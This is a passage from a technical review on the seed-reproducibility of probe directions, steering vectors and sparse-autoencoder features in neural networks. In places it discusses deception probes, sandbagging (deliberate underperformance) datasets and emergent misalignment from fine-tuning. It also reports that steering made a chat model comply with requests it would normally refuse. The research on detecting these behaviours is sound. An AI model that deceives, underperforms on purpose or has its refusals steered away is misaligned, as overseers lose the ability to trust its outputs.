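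Comparing weight updates can understate how much runs agree. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) compared 15 LoRA runs with different seeds, in models that predict brain activity. The weight updates from two seeds had an average cosine of 0.026, but the changes they caused in the predictions had a correlation of 0.93. LoRA builds each update from two thin matrices, one of which starts at random and changes little in training, so updates from different seeds are almost perpendicular regardless of what they do.

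A model's behaviour varies somewhat with the fine-tuning seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned five models for each combination of base model and dataset. The largest variation was in a small Llama model, whose harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds. Every run was still considerably more harmful than the original model.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) instead varied the learning-rate schedule while training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the same risky financial advice. They hoped for a solution that fitted the data equally well with less broad misalignment, but found none that was meaningfully better. The runs may have reached the same solution or different ones that behave alike. Misalignment scores can't show which, since Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found in *Not All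 Misalignment Is Alike* that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways.

### Pretraining from different starting weights

Predictions are easier to compare across pretraining seeds than activations are, because models with the same vocabulary assign probabilities to the same tokens. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) studied PolyPythias, a family of small language models with ten training runs at each of several sizes. They used five seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For each context, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models' predictions p and q, which is the sum of p·log(p/q) over all possible next tokens and is zero when the predictions are identical.

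Agreement between seeds did not simply grow with training:

- Until about step 16, all models gave nearly equal probability to every token, so they differed little.
- From step 16 to 256, they learned how common each token is and became much more alike.
- From step 256 to 2,000, they began to use context and moved apart again, even though each was getting better at prediction.
- After step 2,000, the larger models slowly converged. The smallest hardly did, and ended about as far apart as they had started.

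The models agreed best on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". On rare tokens, they were further apart at the end of training than at the start. The trend with size suggests that today's much larger models would agree better, but the largest model tested had only 410 million parameters.

Models can agree on every prediction and still have different concept directions, as the rotated example shows. Models trained from different seeds can also differ in how a concept affects their behaviour. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) describes a set of BERT language models that differ only in their pretraining seed. It trains several systems on top of each model to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and measures how strongly the results follow gender stereotypes. The average score was 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.11 across pretraining seeds. The standard deviation would have been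 about 0.05 if the pretraining seed made no difference.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, come closest to comparing directions between such models. They fitted maps between the activation spaces of the 25 MultiBERTs and found that early layers matched better than later ones. Their preferred map is an invertible neural network, which can bend the space as well as rotate and stretch it. In a test where they knew the true map, its error was 0.006, compared with 1.09 for linear regression. The test favoured their method, though, because they had generated the true map with another invertible network.

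A curved map is also a weaker basis for comparing concept directions. It can turn parallel lines into curves, so one direction in the first model can correspond to different directions at different points in the second. Two models could then match perfectly under the map even though a concept has a single direction in one model but not in the other.

No published study seems to have compared directions for a named concept across the seeds of PolyPythias or the MultiBERTs. Such a study could use unrelated text to fit a linear map from one seed's activations to another's, apply the map to a concept direction from the first model, and compute the cosine between the result and the second model's own direction. It would need two baselines. One is the cosine between directions computed from separate samples of examples within a single model, because we shouldn't expect a mapped direction to agree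 better than those do. The other is how well the map predicts activations on new texts about the concept, since a poor map would lower the cosine even if both models represented the concept in the same way.

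## When does averaging directions help?

Whether averaging directions from several runs helps depends on why the runs differ. The directions must also share a coordinate system, so they should come from one model or from models with a fitted map between them.

### Noise around a common direction

Suppose each run's direction is a part common to all runs plus noise. The unit vector from run i is

uᵢ = √r·c + √(1 − r)·eᵢ,

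where c is the common direction and eᵢ is that run's noise. Both have length 1, the noise is perpendicular to c, and the noise in one run is independent of the noise in the others, with no preferred direction. On average the noise then adds nothing to the dot product of two runs, so their expected cosine is r.

Averaging s runs leaves the common part unchanged, while the average of the s noise vectors has an expected squared length of 1/s. The expected squared length of the mean is therefore

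r + (1 − r)/s = (1 + (s − 1)r)/s.

Two means from separate sets of s runs share only the common part, so their expected dot product is r. Dividing this by the squared length gives their cosine,

sr / (1 + (s − 1)r).

This treats the lengths as fixed, which is accurate in high dimensions. The cosine between one mean and c is the square root of the same expression. Psychologists call that expression the Spearman–Brown formula and use it to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when they add questions.

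Wehner and Fritz's toxicity probes had a mean cosine of 0.25. If unit-length directions from different runs have that cosine with each other, the mean of ten has a squared length of (1 + 9 × 0.25)/10 = 0.325, and two independent means of ten have a cosine of 0.25/0.325 = 0.77. Each mean has a cosine of 0.88 with the common direction, compared with 0.5 for a single run.

| Runs averaged (r = 0.25) | Cosine between two means | Cosine with the common direction | Length of the mean |
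|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| 30 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first ten runs or so. The model seems reasonable for these probes, since their cosines were all fairly similar and Wehner and Fritz saw no strong clusters. But improving the vector may not noticeably improve detection. In the earlier example with 2,048 coordinates, single probes already had an AUROC of 0.98, even though their cosine with each other was only 0.22, so averaging could improve detection very little.

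The last column matters for steering. The mean of ten runs is only 0.57 times as long as each run's vector, though its component along c is the same. Rescaling the mean to length 1 raises that component from 0.5 to 0.88. Applying the same multiplier to the unrescaled mean and a single run's vector matches neither their lengths nor their side effects, so anyone comparing the two should decide which of these to match.

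### Errors that every run shares

Averaging can't remove an error that all the runs share, because that error is part of c. For example, c can differ from the direction that unlimited data would give. If a probe's loss is a sum over examples and its penalty is fixed, the penalty has ten times as much influence relative to the data with 500 examples as with 5,000. With balanced classes, a strong penalty pulls a logistic probe towards the difference of means, and averaging more small-sample probes doesn't remove this pull.

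The training data can also give every run the same bias. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, studied how deception probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct transfer to three other datasets. The directions a probe weighted heavily seemed to encode surface features of its training source. Other samples from that source would probably have the same features, so averaging directions across samples would preserve them.

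Restricting the probe to certain principal components of the training activations helped. A language model rated each component by whether the texts with the highest and lowest values on it suggested a form of deception that would transfer. Probes limited to the best-rated components closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and an ideal one on a dataset about insider trading, and 25% on one about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

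The wording of the prompt can matter more than the choice of examples. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) built 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B. Each probe was trained to detect whether the system prompt instructed the model to be honest or deceptive, with the same factual statement as the model's reply in both cases. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, and the choice of factual statements 2.5%. Averaging over sets of statements while keeping one pair of prompts would therefore average over the less important factor.

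Averaging can make a direction reproducible even when the data don't determine it. In the flat valley where any steering vector with a + b = 2 works, suppose the starting vectors are random and centred on zero. Each run ends at a different point on the line, and the average of many runs tends to (1, 1). If the starting vectors were centred on (1, −1), the average would tend to (2, 0). Both averages would be highly reproducible, but their positions along the valley would depend only on how the researcher chose the starting vectors.

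### When the runs form two groups

Suppose five of ten runs return direction a and the other five return a perpendicular direction b. The mean is (a + b)/2, which has a length of 0.71 and a cosine of 0.71 with every run. Another ten runs that split evenly would give the same mean, so it is reproducible even though no run returns it.

The formulas above can't reveal this problem because they use only the average cosine. Of the 45 pairs of runs, 20 have a cosine of 1 and 25 have a cosine of 0, for an average of 0.44. Ten noisy runs around a single direction with r = 0.44 would have a mean of the same length. Three checks distinguish the two cases:

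- **The distribution of cosines.** With a single common direction in high dimensions, all the cosines should be close to 0.44. With two groups, they pile up at 0 and 1.
- **Clustering.** An algorithm that groups similar runs should find two groups with high cosines inside each and low cosines between them.
- **Principal components.** The eigenvalues of the 10 × 10 table of cosines measure how much of the runs' total squared length lies along each principal component, if we don't subtract the mean first. A single common direction gives one eigenvalue of 5 and nine of about 0.56. Two groups give two eigenvalues of 5 and eight of zero.

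The largest eigenvalue is 5 in both cases, so detecting the groups requires the second-largest. These checks need enough runs, since three could easily all come from the same group.

The mean of two groups can still be a useful detector. Suppose probe a responds only to direct lies and probe b only to role-played lies. On honest text, their scores are uncorrelated and normal with a standard deviation of 1, and a lie raises the matching probe's score by 2. Probe a then has an AUROC of 0.92 on direct lies and 0.50 on role-played lies. Averaging the two probes gives 0.84 on both kinds, and taking the higher of the two scores gives 0.88.

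Natarajan and colleagues found groups like these among probes trained with different prompts. They wrote prompts for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and forgery, and for seven controls, then correlated the scores of the resulting probes. The probes fell into five clusters. One contained only the counterfeiting probe, and another contained the controls. Correlations within the other three were about 0.85, 0.59 and 0.53.

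Natarajan and colleagues also compared the best all-round probe with probes matched to each kind of deception. Across ten test datasets, a probe with a standard prompt had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The single probe that did best on average on validation data reached 0.721. Choosing the best deception probe for each dataset gave 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because the choice used the test results. The probe that ranked first on one half of a dataset also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They suggest combining several specialised probes but did not test this.

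A single run can also mix different groups of examples, since a difference of means is itself an average over examples. To look for such mixtures, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, paired each activation from the positive texts with its nearest neighbour among activations from the negative texts, subtracted, and trained a small SAE on the differences. In one test case, a vector for unsafe responses contained components related to refusing requests, and removing those components changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. Repeating the difference of means on new samples would not have revealed this, because each sample would contain much the same mixture.

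### Averaging perpendicular vectors

When r = 0, there is no common direction, and the mean of s unit vectors has a length of about 1/√s, or exactly 1/√s if the vectors are all perpendicular to each other. The 800 perpendicular vectors that made a small chat model write code show the effect this loss of length can have.

The experimenter averaged the first 20 of these vectors and added the result to the model's activations. The model wrote no code and refused the test request, as it would have done without steering. With the average of the first three, it complied with the request but still wrote no code. With the average of two, it sometimes wrote code.

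A reader pointed out that these averages were much shorter than the original vectors, so their failure didn't show that the vectors couldn't be combined. The original vectors had lengths of around 20, so the average of 20 of them has a length of 20/√20 ≈ 4.5, and individual vectors had already failed at a length of 7. Multiplying the average of n vectors by √n restores the original length, and when the experimenter did this, the model wrote code again. Rescaling worked less cleanly for some other behaviours. For instance, averages of vectors that had made the model pose science and mathematics problems sometimes made it answer requests it would normally refuse.

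The rescaled average of 20 vectors contains each vector at a length of about 4.5. A vector that short doesn't work alone, so the vectors' effects must add up somehow. But the need for rescaling counts against the purely linear explanation discussed earlier. Averaging preserves the vectors' component along the effective direction, so under that explanation the average should work without rescaling.

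### Averaging runs or pooling their data

If each run uses new examples, the alternative to averaging is a single run on all of them. For a difference of means, the two can be identical. Suppose that every run has the same positive examples, with mean x̄, and its own set of N negative examples, with mean z̄ᵢ. If the s negative sets are equal in size and don't overlap, then

(1/s) Σ(x̄ − z̄ᵢ) = x̄ − (1/s) Σz̄ᵢ = x̄ − z̄,

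where z̄ is the mean of all sN negative examples. The averaged vector is exactly the pooled vector, so averaging gains nothing over pooling and loses nothing. This agrees with Wenkmann and Garreau's result that the variance is inversely proportional to the number of random examples. The same holds for Braun's steering vectors, which are averages of paired differences: ten vectors from 25 separate pairs each average to the vector from all 250 pairs.

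The identity fails if each vector is scaled to length 1 before averaging. For example, the vectors (4, 0) and (0, 2) average to (2, 1), but their unit versions average to (0.5, 0.5), which differs in direction by 18 degrees. Sets of unequal size need weights proportional to their size, and overlapping sets count some examples more than once.

This identity does not hold for logistic probes, and pooling the data is probably better where possible. Wehner and Fritz trained each of their ten probes on 500 examples in over a thousand dimensions, which leaves at least half of those dimensions undetermined. A probe trained on all 5,000 examples would not have this problem. Wehner and Fritz argue that the probes' diversity justifies training several instead of one on the combined data, but they did not test the single probe.

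Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, come closer to a direct comparison. They had GPT-4o write 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative descriptions for each of 16 concepts, such as "bird" and "town". They then trained 1,000 logistic probes per concept, each on 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative descriptions drawn with replacement. The cosines between probes were mostly between 0.8 and 0.9. They computed the probes' mean vector and the variance of each coordinate, then sampled new vectors from a Gaussian with that mean and those variances.

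Vectors sampled near the mean usually classified descriptions at least as accurately as the original probes, but the comparison favours the sampled vectors. Each original probe was tested on descriptions it had not been trained on, while the sampled vectors were tested on all 10,000 descriptions, including those used to train the probes that were averaged.

The 1,000 probes also draw all their examples from one pool of 10,000 descriptions, so they are not independent runs. Averaging them removes the noise from drawing subsets of the pool but not the noise in the pool itself. With r = 0.85 and s = 1,000, the formula predicts a cosine of 0.9998 between two such averages, but only if both are built from the same pool. A second pool of 10,000 descriptions could give a noticeably different average.

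Zhao and colleagues also tested steering with concept vectors for joyful film reviews. They asked Llama-2-7B-chat for angry reviews, steered it towards joy at nine strengths, and had GPT-4o rate the results. An average of vectors sampled within one standard deviation of the mean reached a joyfulness score of 2.98 at its best strength. A single probe trained on the pooled data reached 3.02, and a difference of means reached 1.80. Across all nine strengths, the pooled probe scored higher for joy than the averaged vector (2.01 against 1.76), but its text was somewhat more repetitive or chaotic.

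These differences are probably too small to support Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that their averaged vector is more robust than the pooled probe. They also tested averages of vectors sampled within two, three, four and five standard deviations. If each average covers about 1,000 vectors, as in their other tests, all five averages should be nearly the same vector, because the sampled deviations cancel. Yet the averages' best joyfulness scores ranged from 2.46 to 2.98, so noise in the evaluation seems large enough to explain the difference between averaging and pooling. The weaker result for the difference of means is harder to attribute to noise.

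When runs differ only in their starting weights or data order, averaging their directions doesn't draw on any extra data. It can still help, but there is often a simpler solution. For a linear probe trained without a penalty, averaging over many random starts shrinks the starting weights' contribution towards zero. Starting a single run from zero, or adding a penalty, removes that contribution without any averaging.

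### Averaging TCAV scores

Sometimes the researcher only needs a score computed from the direction. Kim and colleagues introduced CAVs as part of TCAV, a procedure that measures how a concept affects a classifier's output. For each picture of a zebra, for example, the researcher computes the gradient of the zebra logit with respect to the activation and takes its dot product with the CAV for "striped". If this dot product, called the sensitivity, is positive, a small step along the CAV raises the logit. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures with positive sensitivity, so a score near 0.5 suggests no consistent effect.

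Wenkmann and Garreau warn that one run might give a score of 0.7 and another 0.5, which would lead to different conclusions. They recommend a single large run to get a stable vector, but several smaller runs to get a stable score.

The advice differs because the score uses only the sign of each sensitivity. The sensitivity is a linear function of the CAV, so its variance falls as 1/N along with the CAV's. But suppose a picture's gradient is perpendicular to the CAV that unlimited random examples would give. With a finite number of examples, its sensitivity is pure noise and is positive in about half of the runs, however small the noise. If a tenth of the pictures behaved like this and all changed sign together, the score would jump by 0.1 between runs at any N. Wenkmann and Garreau call such pictures borderline points and use them to explain why the score's variance often falls at first and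 then levels off.

Exactly perpendicular gradients should be rare, though. A picture whose sensitivity is close to zero, but not exactly zero, stops changing sign once N is large enough, so the levelling off may not last beyond the 300 random examples Wenkmann and Garreau tested. Another likely cause of the levelling off is that the trained CAVs stop improving over this range. Their fitted curves give these variances for the TCAV score, at the same two layers as the earlier table of CAV variances.

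| Method | ResNet-50, N = 30 | ResNet-50, N = 300 | BERT, N = 30 | BERT, N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.0018 | 0.0005 | 0.0056 | 0.0008 |
| Logistic regression | 0.0027 | 0.0015 | 0.0164 | 0.0075 |

Using ten times as many random examples only roughly halves the variance with logistic regression, but with the difference of means it cuts the variance to about a quarter on ResNet-50 and a seventh on BERT. More random examples can therefore make the score considerably more stable if the method for finding the CAV is good.

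With the concept examples fixed, runs that use separate random examples are independent, so averaging the scores from s runs divides the variance by s. Suppose R random examples are split equally among the runs, so each run gets N = R/s. If the variance of one run's score no longer depends on N, the variance of the average falls as 1/s. If the variance of one run's score still falls as 1/N, each run has s times the variance of one run on all R examples, and the average has the same variance as that large run. Wenkmann and Garreau divided 2,000 random images among different numbers of runs and found that the variance of the average fell as the number of runs grew.

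Averaging the scores from several small runs reduces the variance, but the average can still be biased towards 0.5. Suppose every zebra picture would have a sensitivity of 1 with unlimited random examples, and that with 100 examples the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Each picture then has positive sensitivity in 84% of runs, so the average score approaches 0.84 as runs are added. A single run with 10,000 examples would reduce the noise's standard deviation to 0.1 and give a score of almost exactly 1.

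Kim and colleagues also use a t-test to check whether the scores differ from chance. All the runs use the same concept pictures, so a significant result shows that the effect isn't due to the random examples. The effect could still be due to something peculiar about the concept pictures.

### Keeping disagreement visible

A researcher with several linear probes could keep them all and average their scores on each new activation. This turns out to be the same as averaging their weights. If probe i gives the activation h a raw score of wᵢ·h + bᵢ, then

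(1/s) Σ(wᵢ·h + bᵢ) = w̄·h + b̄,

where w̄ and b̄ are the averages of the weight vectors and the constants. The ten-probe average is therefore just one linear probe, and it is no more expensive to run than any other. *Model soups* (2022) defines both operations for neural networks in general, with the name "soup" for averaged weights and "ensemble" for averaged logits. In a deep network the two usually give different outputs, but in a linear probe they can't.

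The identity also means that the averaged score contains no information about whether the probes agreed. Scores of 4 and −4 average to zero, as do scores of 0 and 0. The maximum is 4 in the first case and 0 in the second, and the spread between the scores is 8 in the first and 0 in the second. Counting how many probes exceed a threshold can also separate the two cases. No single weight vector can reproduce any of these rules in general. These rules reveal only differences between the probes, so they can't detect an error that all the probes make because they respond to the same surface feature.

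Averaging probabilities can also rank activations differently from averaging raw scores, because converting scores to probabilities limits how much one extreme score can contribute. Suppose two logistic probes give one activation raw scores of 6 and −1, and another activation 2 and 2. The first activation has the higher average raw score, 2.5 against 2. But its probabilities are 0.998 and 0.27, which average to 0.63, while the second activation's probabilities average 0.88.

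Whether averaging logits or averaging probabilities works better depends on the probes. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) compares the two for deep networks that each process one kind of input, such as sound or video. On CREMA-D, a dataset of acted emotional speech, averaging logits gave the highest accuracy for every ensemble size from two to eight. Averaging uncalibrated probabilities gave the lowest, and calibrating them first closed part of the gap. This doesn't show which method is best for linear probes trained on the same layer.

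Wehner and Fritz used averaged probabilities to fine-tune a model to be less toxic. They had the model write five responses to each prompt, then trained it to prefer the response with the lowest predicted toxicity over the one with the highest. The toxicity rate fell from 23% to 14% with one probe and to 15% with the average of ten. However, probes that weren't used in the training were better at detecting the remaining toxicity after training with ten probes, with an AUROC of 0.994 compared with 0.938 after training with one.

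In a second experiment, Wehner and Fritz trained the model to imitate toxic comments while penalising activations that the probes classified as toxic. Averaging the ten probes' probabilities gave a mean toxicity rate of 39% over four penalty strengths, while using the probes one at a time in rotation gave 35%. They measured toxicity on only 100 prompts and trained each model with a single seed, so neither difference is strong evidence for or against averaging. The experiments also measure the effect of training against probes, not whether an averaged direction detects toxicity better.

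A researcher can also choose one run instead of combining several. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes training each type of probe on Google's Gemini language models with 100 seeds and keeping the seed with the lowest validation loss. Compared with the median seed, this lowered the test loss by only about 0.003, while changing from a simple linear probe to the best type of probe lowered it by 0.039. The seed that did best on the test data was often much better than the one chosen, but the validation data didn't identify it.

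## Do sparse-autoencoder features reappear under another seed?

Averaging two SAEs is harder than averaging two probes, because a feature in one run may have no counterpart in the other. Published estimates of the share of features that reappear when only the seed changes range from 30% to 93%, but the researchers trained very different SAEs and counted matches differently.

### Nine runs on the same text

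Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of the sixth feed-forward block of Pythia-160M, changing only the starting weights between runs. They counted a feature as shared only if both its encoder and decoder vectors matched, and two runs shared 42% of their features.

The distribution of matched cosines had two peaks, one at high values and one at low values. Features whose encoder and decoder vectors matched the same partner had an average cosine of 0.72, while the rest averaged 0.33. It looks as if some features come back largely intact under a new seed and others don't come back at all. If a new seed only added some noise to every feature, we would expect a single peak.

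Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs and counted the features of one run that had no match in any other. With nine runs, about 35% of features still appeared in only one. If every feature had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each new run, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would be missing from the other eight, so features must differ greatly in how likely they are to reappear. The share found in only one run fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that goes to zero, though nine runs are not many to extrapolate from.

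In Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, two runs shared only 30%. Both the model and the dictionary are larger than in the Pythia experiment, so either could be responsible. To separate some of the influences, Paulo and Belrose changed one setting at a time on Pythia:

- Larger dictionaries had less overlap between seeds.
- Allowing more features to be active on each token also reduced the overlap.
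- Longer training increased it.

Llama's overlap was much lower than that of smaller models with the same ratio of dictionary size to activation size, so that ratio doesn't explain the low figure.

Features that appear in only one run can still be interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each feature, then scored how well the explanation picked out text on which the feature was active. Features that appeared in more runs scored better on average, but many that appeared in only one run also scored well. For example, one feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87. The closest partner that the matching could assign it in another run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only the second SAE would have no sign that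 the first feature was missing. A clear explanation is also only weak evidence that another run would contain the feature.

### Reappearance one feature at a time

Gerasimov and colleagues trained enough SAEs to estimate the probability that each feature reappears. Their main experiment used 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2's residual stream, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active on each token. Each SAE trained on a billion tokens, sampled in the same order in every run, so again only the starting weights differed.

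The mean reappearance probability was about 0.75. This estimates the share of one run's features that have a match in another run, as Paulo and Belrose's 42% does, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Gerasimov and colleagues didn't require the encoder vectors to match. Of all features, 52% were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs) and 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). Given the overall mean, the remaining 38% must have an average probability of about 0.6, so a researcher could find many of these features in one run and miss them in the next.

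These shares vary a lot between models and layers. Unstable features made up only 0.5% of the dictionary at layer 18 of Gemma-2 2B with 16,384 features, but 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M with 65,536. The trend Paulo and Belrose found on Pythia, where larger dictionaries agreed less, does not hold everywhere. Quadrupling the dictionary reduced the unstable share from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but reduced the stable share from 68% to 51% at layer 18 of Gemma.

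Longer training doesn't seem to remove the unstable features. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training length in their main setting from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%. The stable share was still rising slowly at 10 billion tokens, so longer training would probably make some features in the middle group stable. Sampling noise can't explain the unstable features, because all the runs used the same data.

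### How much do the unstable features matter?

The instability of some features would hardly matter if those features did nothing, so Gerasimov and colleagues set some features' strengths to zero and measured the damage in two ways. The first was explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE's reconstruction captures. For the second, they replaced GPT-2's activations with the reconstruction and recorded how much worse the model predicted the next token.

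Unstable features are active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this, the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. Based on these averages, the removed unstable features account for about 1.6 times as many activations as the removed stable ones, so the test is, if anything, biased towards finding that unstable features matter. Removing them still changed explained variance only slightly and prediction only modestly, while removing far fewer stable features did much more damage.

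Stable and unstable features also respond to different kinds of text. Among features with reasonably accurate explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable features and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. A typical unstable feature responds to words that start with "Tor", and a typical stable one to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 sorted 88 out of 100 features into the right group.

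Song and colleagues also found that features that fire more often match better across seeds in Pythia-160M. They grouped matched pairs by how often both features were active. The average cosine similarity rose from 0.51 in the rarest group, which fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, to 0.96 in the most common.

The features with the largest average effect tend to reappear, which is reassuring for someone who wants an overview of what a layer represents but less so for someone who needs one particular feature. Gerasimov and colleagues averaged the effect over ordinary web text, so a feature for a rare behaviour would barely change that average, even if it mattered a great deal on the few tokens where it was active. Rare features are also the least likely to reappear.

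SAEs might produce stable features from any network, even an untrained one. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, and most features were unstable across a wide range of cosine thresholds. Many of the random model's features still had explanations with high scores, so reappearance distinguished the trained model from the random one where explanation scores would not reliably do so. The control also suggests that stable features depend on what GPT-2 learned, since the text and the SAE's training procedure were not enough to produce them. It doesn't show that GPT-2 uses each stable feature in its computation.

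### Where the higher figures come from

Song and colleagues argue that high consistency is achievable. For TopK SAEs, they report an average cosine similarity between matched features (PW-MCC) of about 0.80, which is not the share of features that reappear. They got 0.82 from three SAEs with 16,384 features, trained on layer 8 of Pythia-160M's residual stream, and 0.79 from two runs with 65,536 features on Gemma-2-2B.

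We can roughly estimate the share of Pythia features that pass the usual threshold of 0.7. Song and colleagues also report how many matched pairs fall into each range of cosines, and 83% are above 0.58, so at most 83% can pass. Their average cosine of 0.82 sets a lower limit. Even if every pair below 0.58 were at the top of its range, the pairs above 0.58 would need to average 0.89, which requires at least 54% of all features to be above 0.7. The share is therefore between 54% and 83%, which is compatible with the 75% that Gerasimov and colleagues found on GPT-2. Even the lower limit is above Paulo and Belrose's 42%, so reporting an average instead of a share explains at most part of the difference.

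Matched features with higher cosines tended to have more similar meanings. Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of each pair's explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and those with the lowest cosines averaged 1.7.

The highest figure comes from a much smaller dictionary. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with only 15 features to sort the steps in a model's written reasoning into a few categories. They trained it on activations from Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, a language model trained to reason at length, averaged over each sentence. Across five seeds, an average of 93.3% of features (14 out of 15) had a match with cosine similarity above 0.7, and the mean cosine similarity was 0.886.

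An SAE like this has a far easier task because it has many fewer features than the activation has entries, so it can only pick up the broadest patterns. Averaging over sentences also removes much of the detail that would distinguish one token from another. As Venhoff and colleagues note, the result fits the trend of greater overlap in smaller dictionaries. We can infer little from it about the dictionaries of tens of thousands of features that researchers search for a specific concept. A cosine of 0.886 also still corresponds to an angle of 28 degrees.

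| Study | Activations | Features | What the result measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, feed-forward output | About 131,000 | Share with encoder and decoder cosines of at least 0.7 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, feed-forward output | 32,768 | Same | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | Share with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | 75% |
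| Song and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, residual stream | 65,536 | Mean decoder cosine | 0.79 |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream | 16,384 | Mean decoder cosine | 0.82 |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, sentence averages | 15 | Share with a cosine above 0.7 | 93% |

Song and colleagues found more agreement than Paulo and Belrose, although both used Pythia-160M. Several of Song and colleagues' choices favour a higher figure. They used half as many features and did not require the encoder vectors to match. They also tried several settings for each type of SAE and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC. For TopK on Pythia, this was 20 active features per token, the lowest number they tried. Paulo and Belrose had found that fewer active features meant more overlap.

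Dictionary size can't fully explain the difference. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs with 32,768 features on a version of Pythia-160M, and 57% of the features at layer 7 were stable. Since each stable feature reappears at least 95% of the time, two runs must share at least 54% of their features on average. That is still more than the 42% found for almost the same model with a dictionary of the same size. Other possible explanations include the extra condition on the encoder, the choice of residual stream or feed-forward output, and the training text. These all differ at once, so we can't say how much each contributes.

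### TopK against ReLU

The studies also seem to contradict each other about which type of SAE is more reproducible. Song and colleagues rank TopK first and the standard SAE last or nearly last. The standard SAE uses a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and a penalty on the sum of feature strengths. On Pythia-160M, TopK scored 0.82 and the standard SAE 0.47; on Gemma-2-2B, they scored 0.79 and 0.57. But on GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs overlapped more across seeds than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity.

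Gerasimov and colleagues also found ReLU more stable on GPT-2. Their comparison is the most informative of the three because it includes reconstruction quality. It also includes the JumpReLU SAE, which sets a feature's strength to zero unless it exceeds that feature's learned threshold.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
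| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 3.8% |

With about 60 active features, the ReLU SAE is far more stable than the TopK SAE but reconstructs the activations less well. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. Within each of these two types, allowing more active features does improve reconstruction and reduce stability, but that doesn't explain the whole difference between types. The ReLU SAE with 91 active features has nearly the same explained variance as the TopK SAE with 32, and about a ninth as many unstable features. JumpReLU matches the best TopK SAE on explained variance with a third as many unstable features. In both cases, the more stable SAE uses more active features to reach similar explained variance, so its codes are harder to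 read.

The most likely reason ReLU did so badly for Song and colleagues is dead features, which are almost never active but still count towards PW-MCC because it averages over the whole dictionary. Dead features get little or no training signal, so their decoder vectors may match those in another run no better than chance. Song and colleagues report that their standard SAE had many dead features and that these lowered its average. Suppose half the dictionary were dead and matched at 0.15, about the level expected by chance, while the other half matched at 0.80. The average would be 0.475, almost exactly the figure for the standard SAE on Pythia, even though the working features agreed as well as TopK's. The true proportions may be different, but a low PW-MCC could mean either that the features in use are unstable or that many features are dead.

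Gerasimov and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a loss term that trains dormant features to reconstruct whatever the rest of the SAE has missed. Another solution is to leave dead features out of the comparison. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a feature as alive only if the cosine between its encoder and decoder vectors is above 0.1. The features fell into two clearly separate groups on this measure, so the exact cut-off made little difference.

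The choice of settings may matter too. Song and colleagues picked each type's settings for agreement alone, so the selected SAEs differ in sparsity and reconstruction quality. On Pythia, the best penalty for the standard SAE was the largest they tried, so a larger one might have done better. The ranking also changed between models. JumpReLU was close to the bottom on Pythia, at 0.49, but second on Gemma, at 0.74.

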